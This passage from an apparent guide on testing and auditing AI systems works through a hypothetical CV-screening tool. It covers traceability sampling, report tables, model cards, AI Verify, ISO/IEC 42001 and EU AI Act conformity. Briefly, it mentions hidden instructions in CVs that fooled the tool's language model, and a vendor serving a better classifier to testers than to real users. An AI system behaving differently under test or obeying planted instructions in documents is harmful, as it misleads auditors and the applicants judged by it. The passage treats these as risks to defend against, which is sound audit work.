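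Following the advice in the experiment led to a reasonable choice every time, because the four main candidates were about equally good, and the harm appeared only across many choices. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people would miss an obvious mistake. The participants were also online volunteers, most with little or no hiring experience. But a study by the EU Policy Lab (2025) found that human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany were just as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one programmed for fairness.

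Experience helps reviewers more when the AI's errors are visible, but even very experienced reviewers can be misled. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions that were sometimes deliberately wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones.

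Human review can reduce bias. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) studied recruiters who used AI recommendations. On a measure of gender fairness, where higher is fairer, the recommendations alone scored at most 0.699, and the score was 0.791 after recruiters reviewed them. An employer should therefore compare groups on both the tool's scores and the recruiters' final choices, but should not rely on recruiters to remove bias found in the scores.

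### Tracing 60 decisions

Clause 1.5 calls for traceability, and AI Verify has detailed process checks for it, covering model versions, training data, inputs, outputs and the history of each deployment. But a policy of logging everything doesn't prove that anyone can reconstruct a particular decision. Verma and colleagues list incomplete documentation and poor logging among the main obstacles to auditing AI.

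The test is to pick 60 decisions at random and have someone outside the development team try to trace each one within a fixed time, say two hours. A decision counts as traced only if that person finds all of the following:

- the versions of the classifier, the language model and the system prompt
- the application as the tool received it, and the training data behind that version of the classifier
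- the score and summary that the recruiter saw
- the person responsible for the decision, and whether they followed the score

The sample should come from the employer's list of applications, because a sample of the tool's log can't include decisions missing from the log.

Suppose the tester traces 51 of the 60, or 85 percent. The Wilson formula, which works better than the simplest method for small samples, gives the 95 percent interval. With p = 0.85, n = 60 and z = 1.96:

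(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n) = (0.882 ± 0.096) / 1.064

The interval runs from about 74 to 92 percent. At 20,000 applications a month, about 1,600 to 5,200 decisions could not be fully traced. The tool clearly fails if the risk committee requires 95 percent, but if it requires 90 percent, the result is inconclusive and the tester should draw a larger sample.

The nine failures deserve more attention than the percentage. If six come from one week when the language model's owner updated it without notice, the vendor needs a fixed version or an automatic record of changes. If all nine lack a responsible person, the employer has an organisational problem that better software won't fix.

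Two further checks make the test harder to pass on documentation alone. The tester can run the stored application through the recorded version of the classifier and check whether the score is the same, though the language model's summary may vary between runs. The tester can also contact the people named as responsible and ask whether they knew about the role and had the authority to change the result, since a name in a log is poor evidence of accountability if that person no longer works at the company.

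### Effects on society and the environment

AI Verify's environmental check, process 11.1.1, covers matters such as energy, water, waste and misleading green claims. Its social check, process 11.2.1, covers skills, job quality, creative work, discriminatory norms and people's ability to learn and make decisions. For both, the AI Verify Foundation suggests interviews and impact studies. As evidence, the organisation needs a record that it considered and measured the environmental impact, but for the social impact it only needs a record that it considered it.

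That difference is reasonable, because some environmental effects are easy to measure but the total effect is much harder to establish. If a CV summary takes one watt-hour of electricity (an invented figure), 20,000 summaries take 20 kilowatt-hours. The total effect also depends on how the electricity was generated, how much of the language model's training to attribute to this customer, and whether the tool replaces other work or encourages more people to apply.

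Social effects depend even more on what happens outside the system. Suppose a tool misses 35 percent of qualified applicants, and one of them applies to five employers. If the employers use different tools with the same miss rate and independent errors, the chance that all five miss this applicant is 0.35^5, or about 0.5 percent. If they all use the same tool and it repeats its errors, the chance is 35 percent. A test of the tool gives the same result in both cases, although all five employers miss a much larger share of qualified applicants in the second.

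A test of one system also can't show who would have got the job without it. When the tool moves one applicant onto a shortlist, another usually drops off, so a gain for one group at one employer may not be a gain across the whole labour market. Measuring that wider effect takes studies of real hiring. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites two such studies, but each covers only one market or company. In one, algorithmic recommendations increased the share of vacancies filled in an online labour market. The other linked a retailer's job test to how long new employees stayed.

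An employer can report, for example, the energy used per 1,000 applications and who received interviews and jobs before and after it introduced the tool. It should describe these as its own results, not as evidence that the tool reduces inequality. It can also share anonymised data with researchers who can combine figures from many employers.

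## Writing the report on a system

Once testing ends, the employer must explain the results, checklists and logs to people who took no part in the work. Those people have different decisions to make, and a figure that helps one may mislead another. When Singapore launched AI Verify, it intended the toolkit's reports for developers, managers and business partners, according to the Ministry of Communications and Information's *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022). That list did not include job applicants, who would have little use for a report written for business partners.

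| Reader | Decision | What the reader needs | What would mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Whether to ask for a review | What the tool does, the main factors, how to object | "A person makes the final decision", if nobody opens low-scoring applications |
| Client (here, the employer buying from the vendor) | Whether to buy, and on what terms | Results for its own jobs and languages | Good results for the language model alone |
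| Board | Whether to launch, delay or stop | The worst result, how many people it affects, who must act | An overall grade |
| Regulator | Whether to investigate | The counts behind each rate, the definitions, past complaints | One favourable measure of fairness |
| Auditor | Whether the evidence supports the claims | Raw outputs, logs, a test plan dated before the results | Examples chosen by the vendor |

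All versions of the report should draw on one record of the evidence, or they will soon contradict each other. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built this way. It stores each published test result once, with its details, and has separate displays for researchers and for policy readers.

### AI Verify's summary report

AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023) is a 71-page example of a report on a fictional company's model for predicting whether loan applicants will default. An early page gives the number of tests and checks. Each principle then has its own section, which lists the steps the company did not fully carry out, explains what that could mean and makes recommendations. An annex lists the individual checks and their answers.

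The summary page shows 32 "yes", 29 "no" and 24 "not applicable" answers, and "3 / 3" under "tests successfully run". The "3 / 3" means only that the software finished running three tests, but a board member could easily take it for a good result. In one test, the model's accuracy fell from 50 percent to 26 percent when the software altered the data. Another found gaps between two gender groups, and the company had to decide whether they were acceptable. The pages on these tests give no sample sizes or margins of error.

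The report puts the 29 "no" answers on the same page as the "yes" answers. The Foundation recognises only unmodified reports as AI Verify Reports, so a vendor that deletes the "no" answers loses the right to call its report by that name.

AI Verify has "no pass or fail", according to AI Verify Foundation's leaflet *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit*. The 2022 launch notice and IMDA's *About artificial intelligence (AI)* also warn that the toolkit does not guarantee that a system is completely safe or free from bias. These documents describe earlier editions, but the 2025 framework has no pass marks either. A vendor that claims to have "passed AI Verify" is therefore wrong, whatever its answers were. It could correctly say that it completed the checklist on a certain date, and should give the three counts.

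Process 1.1.6 of the 2025 framework lists what an organisation should report publicly, including accuracy, intended uses, limitations, the risk assessment, mitigation measures and training materials. The suggested evidence adds confidence scores, red-teaming results and the origin of the training data, where applicable. These are sensible subjects, but the list leaves out most of what a reader needs to interpret a number: the version, the date, the sample size, the threshold and the tester. An organisation could tick "yes" even if all it reported about accuracy was "90 percent". The list also leaves out fairness results.

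### Model cards and system cards

Process 1.7.2 recommends publishing a model card or system card where the public interest warrants it or it would help build trust. A model card is a short, structured description of a trained model. Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019, and *MetaGAI* (2026) lists its usual contents as intended use, evaluation settings, performance and limitations. A system card should describe the whole product, including filters, access controls and human review. According to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), however, most system cards concentrate on the model and omit components such as logging and rate limits.

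A reader may not notice a gap in a card, because its author chooses what to include. An AI Verify report has a fixed list of questions and shows which ones got a "no". But a card is better at explaining what a system is for and where nobody should use it.

Recent studies have found many cards incomplete. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. More than 90 percent covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing needs. About 65 percent covered safety evaluation and 60 percent bias, often superficially, and only about 20 percent covered interpretability. The cards used 947 different section names, and information about usage appeared under 97 of them, which makes comparison very slow. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined inventories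 of the components of models on the same site, and found the largest gaps in the fields that come from model cards. About 65 percent of models with a cited research paper also had their datasets identified, compared with 35 percent of those without one.

A complete card can still be wrong. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites earlier research that found a significant gap between the performance providers claim and what others get when they deploy the model. Outsiders rarely check these claims. Reuel and colleagues analysed about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and found that only one party had reported a result for 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their figures differed by more than the researchers' 5 percent threshold in about half of cases.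 For 96.5 percent of results, at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the test was missing, such as the settings used to generate the answers.

The largest developers publish much longer reports, but these have gaps too. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares three reports from spring 2025 with a reporting checklist from *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), which covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. At least one report satisfied 16 of 23 criteria fully or in part. None gave an example question or specified what result would prove its conclusions wrong.

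One case shows how much a missing detail can matter. OpenAI's report on its o3 model gave it a score of 59 percent on a virology test, the same as the earlier o1, which suggests no progress. OpenAI had used a version of the test with one correct answer per question. When the test's maker later used a harder version, in which a model had to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 35 percent. OpenAI's report named the version it used but didn't explain how that choice could affect the results.

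### What a results table needs

A reader should be able to interpret each result without calling the vendor. That takes at least 11 items.

| Item | What to write | Likely mistake without it |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Every model, the system prompt and the filters | Applying old results to a changed product |
| Date | When the testing took place | Treating last year's result as current |
| Scope | Jobs, languages, users and permitted uses | Relying on English results for Polish CVs |
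| Test | The exact method and variant | Comparing an easy test with a hard one |
| Sample | Number and source of cases, and any exclusions | Trusting a perfect score on 20 cases |
| Threshold | The limit, who approved it and when | Assuming that "acceptable" has a standard meaning |
| Result | Counts as well as percentages | Missing how few cases a rate covers |
| Uncertainty | A 95 percent interval or upper bound | Reading a rough estimate as exact |
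| Tester | Who ran the test and who paid | Mistaking a self-test for an outside check |
| Untested risks | A list, with reasons | Taking silence for a good result |
| Failures | What failed, what changed, what remains | Assuming that somebody fixed the problem |

Exclusions can change a result more than any other item. An audit reported in *Rollout Cards* (2026) found 37 discrepancies in reporting rules, such as how to count a run that breaks down, across 50 popular software repositories for research on AI agents. Applying a different rule to the same saved outputs could reverse the order of two models. The recruitment tool could have the same problem. If it produces no summary for 20 of 300 CVs and makes a serious error in 14 of the other 280, its error rate is 5 percent if the missing summaries are excluded (14/280) and 11 percent if they count as errors (34/300). Either figure may be useful,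 but the report has to give the numbers of CVs, missing summaries and serious errors, and the rule for counting missing summaries.

IMDA also recommends reading the failed cases, because a low score sometimes comes from a faulty LLM judge rather than the application. If that happened, the report should mention it.

### A specimen report

The employer's report to its board could fit on a page. The version numbers, dates and actions below are invented, but the figures come from earlier sections.

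**Recruitment tool: test results, November 2026**

The tool will stay limited to the sales pilot because it missed one threshold and its fairness results are not good enough to approve wider use.

This report covers classifier 3.2, system prompt 14 and a language model version fixed on 12 October 2026. The tests cover English CVs for sales jobs. The risk committee approved the thresholds on 1 October, before testing began.

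| Test | Sample | Threshold | Result, with 95% interval or bound | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate ratio, group B to group A | 1,000 applications | At least 0.80 | 0.70 (0.56 to 0.88) | Sample below threshold; underlying ratio uncertain |
| Gap in the share of qualified applicants shortlisted | 360 qualified applicants | At most 5 points | 0 points (−10 to +10) | Inconclusive |
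| One applicant's data in another's summary | 300 trials | No leaks | 0 leaks (true rate up to 1.0%) | Met |
| Past decisions traced completely | 60 decisions | At least 95% | 51, or 85% (74% to 92%) | Missed |

The employer's audit staff ran the tests, and trained assessors judged the applicants' qualifications without seeing the scores. No outside firm has checked the results.

**Failures and action**

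Six of the nine untraced decisions were made in the week the language model's owner updated the model, so the vendor now uses a fixed version. The other three had no named decision-maker, and the software now requires a name. A second panel will re-rate group B applicants marked as unqualified. The audit staff will then repeat the fairness tests on about 4,100 applications.

The tests did not cover CVs in other languages, scanned CVs, hidden instructions in CVs, or combinations of traits, such as older women. Managers may not use the score on existing staff.

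A real report would name the two groups and attach the counts behind the first two rows.

An applicant has no use for most of this. The employer could reduce it to four sentences:

> We use software to score applications and summarise CVs, and our recruiters rarely read applications with low scores. In a test of 1,000 applications, the software shortlisted 30% of people from group A and 21% from group B, and we are still investigating whether this is unfair. In 300 trials, we found no summary that contained another person's personal details. We could not fully trace how we reached 9 of 60 past decisions. If you think we got your application wrong, you can reply to this email within 30 days, and a person who can change the result will review it free of charge.

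The short version leaves out the intervals and the version numbers but keeps both unfavourable results. If the employer had to shorten it further, it should cut the third sentence first and keep the last, which is the only one an applicant can act on. The employer should also test the text on a few applicants before sending it, as medicines companies do with their leaflets.

### Correct figures in a misleading report

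A report can mislead even if every number in it is correct. For example, if the vendor published only the second and third rows of the specimen table, a reader would learn only that the tool treats qualified people equally and leaks nothing.

A vendor could repeat a test and report only the best run. If a tool makes serious errors in 4 percent of its summaries, it has about a 9 percent chance of making no more than one error in a sample of 100. With ten separate samples, the chance that at least one looks this good is about 60 percent. The best protection is a dated list of planned tests. The vendor gives this list to the client before testing and later publishes it with a result or an explanation next to each entry.

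An overall score can also hide failures. The three main figures in the specimen are a ratio of 0.70, 85 percent of decisions traced and 100 percent of trials without a leak. Their average is 85 percent, which looks respectable but is meaningless because a selection-rate ratio and a tracing rate measure different things. If the board wants a one-line summary, the report should give the decision and the worst result.

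Even careful overall scores can give opposite impressions of a developer, so a buyer who sees only one could badly misjudge the company. Mamirov and colleagues put xAI among the developers with about 80 percent on their documentation score. In the same month, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave xAI 14 out of 100. The first score gives most weight to public documentation of a model's safety and risks, while the second also covers matters such as training data, computing power and how people use the product.

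People also tend to keep using results after the system has changed. Mamirov and colleagues found that developers rarely update a model's documentation after major changes to the model. *Blueprints of Trust* recommends "living" system cards that record updates, failures and fixes. For the recruitment tool, the report should specify which changes invalidate which results. A new language model invalidates the leak result. It doesn't affect the selection-rate ratio, since the classifier alone produces the scores, but it could change whom recruiters choose from the shortlist. After an update, the employer should mark each affected result "not retested" until someone repeats the test.

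The claim "aligned with the OECD principles" needs the most caution. AI Verify Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the testing framework as aligned with principles such as the OECD's. The Foundation also says the software's summary report shows a company's alignment with the framework. A vendor could combine these two statements and advertise a tool as "aligned with the OECD principles". The fictional lender could make the same claim, despite its 29 "no" answers and a model that loses half its accuracy on altered data.

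Readers may take "aligned" to mean that somebody checked and approved the tool, but the OECD doesn't check or approve tools. The employer could write instead: "We organised our tests under the OECD's five principles. The results cover parts of clauses 1.2, 1.4 and 1.5. We have no results for 1.1 or 1.3, and the OECD has not assessed this tool." This wording is less impressive, but it gives a client specific points to ask about.

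### Trade secrets and security

Companies have some good reasons to withhold information. Mamirov and colleagues note that detailed documentation can reveal training methods and data sources to competitors. If the vendor published the hidden instructions that fooled its language model, applicants could copy them into their CVs. Published test questions and their answers can also end up in the training data of later models, which inflates those models' scores.

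These reasons justify withholding source code, model weights, attack prompts and most test questions, but not results. A competitor learns almost nothing useful from a sample size, a threshold or a selection-rate ratio, although a poor ratio may embarrass the vendor. Commercial pressure doesn't explain all the secrecy, since IBM faces it too and scored 95 in the index where xAI scored 14.

AI Verify's advice on confidentiality is risky. It tells organisations to safeguard intellectual property when they report (Process 1.1.6), and its sample report suggests that a company with confidentiality concerns could group the factors behind a model's predictions into "more generic categories which are non-sensitive". The eight factors in the fictional loan model include age, gender and race. Grouping them as "personal details" would hide the model's use of these three, which most needs explaining.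 A company that wants to protect its model could withhold the exact weight of each factor but should still name the sensitive ones.

For security tests, the vendor can publish the number of attempts, the kinds of attack and the success rate, and show the prompts only to an auditor who has agreed to keep them confidential. Similarly, when a developer left out a detail because it was sensitive, Reed and colleagues counted it as reported if a third party had attested to it. They also recommend publishing one example question, redacted if necessary, because it shows readers what a private test involves and reveals very little.

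Protecting applicants' privacy sometimes requires withholding results too. If only three disabled people applied for a job, publishing their results could reveal who was rejected. The employer can give the exact counts to the auditor and tell everyone else that the group was too small for a conclusion. Whatever the reason for withholding a result, the report should mark it "withheld" and explain why, so that readers don't think the test was never run.

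## Having the work checked by outsiders

In the specimen report, the employer's own audit staff ran the tests, so a client or a rejected applicant may reasonably want someone else to check the results. Companies use words like "assessed" and "certified" for very different arrangements, some of which involve no outsider.

| Arrangement | Who examines what | Usual access | What the result means | What it leaves open |
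|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The vendor or employer reviews its own system, for instance with AI Verify | Its own records and systems | The organisation stands by its answers | Whether anyone else would agree |
| Hired tester | A testing firm measures agreed risks in one version | A test account, sometimes logs and documents | That version got these results on these tests | Other risks and later versions |
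| Certified management system | A certification body reviews how an organisation manages AI | Policies, records, interviews with staff | The organisation's procedures meet a standard | Whether any particular product works well |
| EU conformity assessment | The provider, or for some systems a notified body, checks a high-risk system against the AI Act | Technical documentation; a notified body can demand more | The provider declares that the system meets the law | Whether an outsider checked it, unless a notified body took part |

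### Singapore's accredited testers

An employer hiring a testing firm may struggle to tell whether it is competent or just persuasive. The AI Verify Foundation's AI Tester Accreditation Programme, which began on 14 October 2026, is meant to help. The foundation's launch notice doesn't name the first accredited firms, but AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) and Chee list them: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. AIDX, Resaro and Vulcan had already tested applications in the Global AI Assurance Pilot.

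AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* gives five criteria:

- Technical competence. The Foundation checks the particular testing services a firm claims to offer against guidelines such as IMDA's Starter Kit.
- Good standing, which means a relevant track record and a commitment to do business in Singapore.
- Financial sustainability.
- Operational readiness and capacity.
- A declared scope of business that matches what the firm can do.

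Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months. A year is a sensible length because testing methods are still changing quickly. For example, IMDA released its guide to testing AI agents on the day it announced the first five firms. When a firm applies for renewal, the Foundation can check that it has kept up and apply any new requirements.

Ng Cher Pong, IMDA's chief executive, said that accreditation recognises specific competencies, so it doesn't mean a firm can test every type of AI system. It also doesn't guarantee that the systems a firm tests are safe. The Foundation warns that an assessment won't cover newly emerging risks, differences in deployment, problems that arise when a system connects to other companies' systems, or changes made afterwards. The client is still responsible for deciding whether to accept the remaining risk.

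For the recruitment tool, the programme's most important limit is that it is for firms that test generative AI applications. Accreditation is therefore evidence that a firm can test the CV summaries, but not that it can test the classifier, which carries the risk the employer ranked first. The employer should ask for the documented scope of a firm's accreditation and for separate proof that the firm has tested classifiers for bias.

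Accrediting a tester is easy to confuse with certifying a product. GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* uses "certify" for the testers, and a vendor might call its tool "certified" because an accredited firm tested it.

Two accredited firms could still test the same tool in such different ways that nobody could compare their results. To reduce this problem, Singapore has proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, which covers benchmark tests and red teaming for generative AI. IMDA and EnterpriseSG expect it to make results easier to reproduce and compare (*Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*, 2026). In April 2026 it was still a proposal, on the agenda of the international AI standards committee's meeting in Singapore. Such proposals often take years to become published standards, so a vendor that claims to follow this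 one should specify which draft it used. The proposal concerns methods, so employers would probably still have to set their own thresholds.

### Why a certified management system is not a tested product

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for organisations that develop or use AI. According to the Singapore Accreditation Council's *Launch of ISO IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme*, it contains requirements for establishing, implementing, maintaining and continually improving an AI management system. In practice, organisations need policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments, records and regular reviews.

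Certifying an AI management system involves three organisations. The vendor runs the system. A certification body audits it by reading documents, interviewing staff and sampling records, and usually returns each year during a three-year cycle. A national accreditation body checks that the certification body is competent. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets out the requirements for certification bodies that audit AI management systems, including what their auditors need to know about AI. A vendor that advertises its product as meeting ISO/IEC 42006 has therefore misunderstood the standard.

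Accredited certification to ISO/IEC 42001 is fairly new. The Singapore Accreditation Council opened its programme for the standard on 17 February 2025. That November, the certification body BSI, which already had Dutch accreditation, announced that it was the first to be accredited by UKAS, the United Kingdom's accreditation body (BSI, 2025). Firms without accreditation can also sell certificates, so a buyer should check who accredited the certifier.

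None of the three organisations has to measure how well the recruitment tool treats applicants. Suppose the vendor's policy requires a fairness test before each release and requires a committee to review any selection-rate ratio below 0.80. Classifier 3.2 gets 0.70. The committee records its reasons and approves the release. The auditor finds the test result, the minutes and a signature, all as the policy requires. The vendor keeps its certificate, and the tool still shortlists a smaller share of group B than of group A. A good auditor might question the committee's reasons, but ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't set a minimum ratio.

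A vendor's management system certificate may cover only one office or product line, and it doesn't cover what the employer does with the tool. It is still useful evidence on some points, because a vendor with a working management system is more likely to record model versions, warn customers about updates and investigate complaints. The employer should ask for the certificate, the statement of its scope and the test results for the product.

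### How the EU turns principles into duties

The European Commission's *AI Act* lists CV-sorting software for recruitment among the high-risk uses of AI. The Act covers many of the same topics as the OECD Principles, but it assigns legal duties to particular companies. The "provider" is the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, which in this case is the vendor. The table gives the closest matches between the two texts, which are a matter of interpretation.

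| OECD clause | Main duties for a high-risk recruitment tool | Who has the duty |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Growth and well-being | No close match | Nobody |
| 1.2 Rights, fairness, privacy | Check training data for bias (Article 10); make human oversight possible (14) and assign competent people to it (26) | Vendor; employer for the last |
| 1.3 Transparency | Give the employer usable instructions (13); tell applicants that the employer uses the system (26) | Vendor; employer |
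| 1.4 Robustness and safety | Reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (15) | Vendor |
| 1.5 Accountability | Manage risks (9), document the system (11), enable logging (12), manage quality (17) | Vendor |

Unlike clause 1.4 of the OECD Principles, the law specifies who must act. It gives less guidance on how accurate a system must be, requiring only "appropriate" accuracy.

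Before selling a high-risk system, the provider has to complete a conformity assessment. For recruitment tools, Article 43(2) of the Act prescribes "internal control", in which the provider checks its own quality management, compares its technical documentation with the legal requirements, and confirms that its development process and monitoring match the documentation. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, registers the system in an EU database and applies the CE mark. No notified body takes part, so Verma and colleagues are wrong to include hiring systems among the high-risk systems that notified bodies evaluate through external audits.

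A CE mark on a recruitment tool will therefore mean that the vendor has declared its own product compliant. Buyers could easily mistake it for outside approval. The mark should still be worth more than a voluntary checklist, because the authorities can demand the documentation and penalise vendors that break the rules.

Notified bodies have a larger role in assessing some biometric systems, and AI in products such as medical devices where the law on those products requires an outside check. Few bodies were ready for this work, so the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lets bodies already approved under certain product laws assess high-risk AI in the same products if they meet some conditions. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

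### Harmonised standards and the postponed dates

Harmonised standards are supposed to turn words such as "appropriate" into something a provider can check. The European Commission requests a standard, and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write it. Once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a system that meets the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. A provider may use another method, but then has to show that the method is good enough.

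CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines for the standards in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The first standard, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert records that it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October. It covers the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI systems, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The other standards were still in development in October 2026.

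A vendor can therefore gain the presumption for its quality management but not yet for its training data, its accuracy or its arrangements for human oversight. A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't bring the presumption, because that standard is not one of the Act's harmonised standards. There is no harmonised standard for the rented language model either. The Commission hadn't requested standards for general-purpose models by October, and the code of practice it recommends for them doesn't carry the same legal presumption.

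The missing standards were one reason for postponing the duties on high-risk systems. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before those duties were due to apply to recruitment tools. The main dates are now as follows.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans, including one on emotion recognition in workplaces |
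| 2 August 2025 | Rules on notified bodies and general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining rules |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including recruitment tools |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

An employer that buys a recruitment tool before December 2027 can't rely on these duties to protect its applicants, but it can write the same requirements into its contract with the vendor.

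### What an outsider needs to see

A tester with only a test account can submit CVs and record the scores, which is enough to compare groups or measure the effect of typing errors. To find out whether past hiring decisions distorted the training data, or whether the employer's recruiters ever open low-scoring applications, the tester also needs data, logs and interviews.

The AI Act is a useful model for how much access to request. A notified body can examine the data used for training and testing, and it can demand further tests or run them itself. If these steps don't settle the matter, it can request access to the trained model. A hired tester has only the rights in its contract, so the employer should negotiate similar rights before signing. The vendor also can't grant access it doesn't have. The amended Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing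 on the information and technical access the provider needs. For this tool, those suppliers include the owner of the language model.

Access to personal data is harder to arrange. EU law restricts the use of data on ethnic origin and health, which a fairness test may need. The 2026 regulation extends an exception to deployers of high-risk systems, allowing them to use such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The safeguards still limit who may see the records, so an outside auditor may have to inspect the employer's code and the resulting counts without taking a copy of the data.

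Even a tester with good access may be testing a different system from the one in use. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) cites the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which cars ran differently during emissions tests than on the road. A recruitment vendor could do the same by connecting the test account to a better classifier. A simple defence is to take real applications from the employer's log, run them through the test account and compare the scores. With the employer's consent, the tester could also send fictitious applications through the ordinary website, where the vendor can't tell them from real ones.

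Scaramuzza and colleagues propose a cryptographic defence that also protects trade secrets. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For the classifier, it could work like this:

1. The vendor publishes a digital fingerprint of the approved classifier. The fingerprint identifies the model but doesn't reveal its parameters.
2. The auditor supplies a set of CVs, x.
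3. The vendor runs the classifier, whose secret parameters are w, and returns the scores, y.
4. The vendor also sends a proof that C(x, w) = y, where C is the classifier's calculation written as a long series of additions and multiplications.
5. The auditor checks the proof against the fingerprint without ever seeing w.

The auditor then knows that the approved classifier produced those scores. The proof doesn't show that the CVs were representative or that the assessors' judgements were fair, so it replaces only one part of an audit. Producing proofs also takes a lot of computation. Scaramuzza and colleagues consider the full method suitable for on-demand audits, and they measured it on models for tabular data and an image classifier, all much smaller than the tool's language model.

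Proving only a random sample of decisions is less expensive. Suppose the vendor has to prove 1 percent of all scores, chosen after it has produced them. If it secretly used another classifier for 300 applicants, the chance that the sample includes at least one of their scores is 1 − 0.99^300, or 95 percent. For 50 applicants, it is only 39 percent.

### Who pays, who sets the scope and who may publish

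Companies usually pay for outside examinations of their own systems, just as they pay their own financial auditors. This doesn't make the findings false, but a testing firm that hopes for another contract next year has a reason to describe a bad result gently.

Letting the vendor control the scope can do more damage than letting it pay for the testing. The vendor could hire an accredited firm to test only for data leaks and insulting language, so that nobody measures the selection rates. Letting the vendor control publication has a similar effect, because if the contract makes the findings confidential, the vendor can withhold a bad report and release a good one.

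In Singapore, none of the five accreditation criteria that the AI Verify Foundation published before the launch covers a firm's independence from its clients or its right to publish. The EU is stricter with notified bodies, which must be independent of the provider and of anyone else with an economic interest in the system. But the provider still chooses its notified body and pays it.

The accreditor can also have interests of its own. The AI Verify Foundation publishes testing tools, accredits firms that may use them and offers to introduce those firms to customers. It charges no fees, so it doesn't depend on income from the firms it judges. But it wants the market for AI testing to grow, and rejecting most applicants would make that harder.

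An employer can protect itself with a few terms in the contract:

- The employer hires the tester, and the tester discloses any other income from the vendor.
- The employer's risk committee, not the vendor, sets the scope.
- The fee is the same whatever the result.
- The tester publishes its own summary within, say, 60 days. The vendor may correct factual errors and ask for attack prompts to stay confidential, but it can't change the conclusions.
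- The tester may publicly correct anyone who misquotes its findings.

If a vendor refuses the fourth term, the employer should at least publish the scope of the test and state that the full results are confidential.

### Whether auditing improves systems or only their paperwork

An independent auditor with full access can still check the wrong things. Verma and colleagues cite the accounting scholar Michael Power, who argued in 1996 that auditing is "an active process of making things auditable". Auditors need evidence to inspect, so organisations create forms, logs and committees to produce it. These then count as good management, whether or not the underlying work has improved.

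An audit could easily make the recruitment tool's records more complete without improving human review. If an auditor asks for proof that humans review the scores, the employer might add a box marked "reviewed" to the recruiter's screen, and recruiters might tick it for every application on the shortlist. The log would be complete at the next audit, but the recruiters would catch no more wrong scores than before and have slightly less time for each CV.

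In *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools*, Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2026) analysed the OECD's catalogue as it stood on 17 July 2025. It contained 938 tools, including 24 trust or quality marks, which are labels for AI that meets certain criteria. Most tools concentrated on transparency, fairness and robustness, and far fewer covered explainability, digital security or environmental sustainability. The marks mostly applied to testing and operation, with little on design or data collection. The researchers warn that relying on late audits encourages a checkbox mentality and means faults are found when they are expensive to fix.

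That last point is persuasive for the recruitment tool, whose main weakness dates from the choice to train the classifier on past hiring decisions. Testing for a mark could reveal the resulting gap between groups, but by then the vendor might have to rebuild the classifier. The counts are weaker evidence, because they use the OECD's own categories and don't show how good each tool is or how many organisations use it. Marks also naturally concentrate on finished systems, because buyers want to know about the product they are about to buy.

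People who build the assurance market reply that leaving auditors unchecked would be worse. BSI describes a rush of firms advertising AI audits and warns of a possible "wild west" of unchecked providers. UKAS's chief executive, Matt Gantley, expects accredited certification to be essential to strengthening confidence in AI. The AI Verify Foundation argues that specialist testers are scarce and that businesses struggle to choose between them. All three organisations benefit if more companies pay for accredited services, but they are right that buyers need a way to recognise incompetent auditors.

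Their reply doesn't answer Power, because an accredited auditor may be very good at inspecting records that have little to do with how applicants fare. A better answer is that records can make real improvements possible. The employer in the specimen report found nine decisions it couldn't trace, and fixed the causes, only because it had a log to compare with its list of applications.

Auditors can check whether a record has this kind of value by comparing it with a measurement the organisation didn't prepare. For the "reviewed" box, that measurement is the planted-error test. If recruiters tick the box for every application but catch only half of the planted errors, the auditor should report the catch rate and give the ticked boxes very little weight.

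## Comparing organisations through public reports

A buyer choosing between suppliers may want to know how each one manages AI in general, as well as how one of its products did in a test. The Hiroshima reporting framework is a questionnaire in which organisations describe how they identify risks, test their systems and share the results. The OECD runs it for the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, and publishes the answers in full.

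### From the OECD Principles to 39 questions

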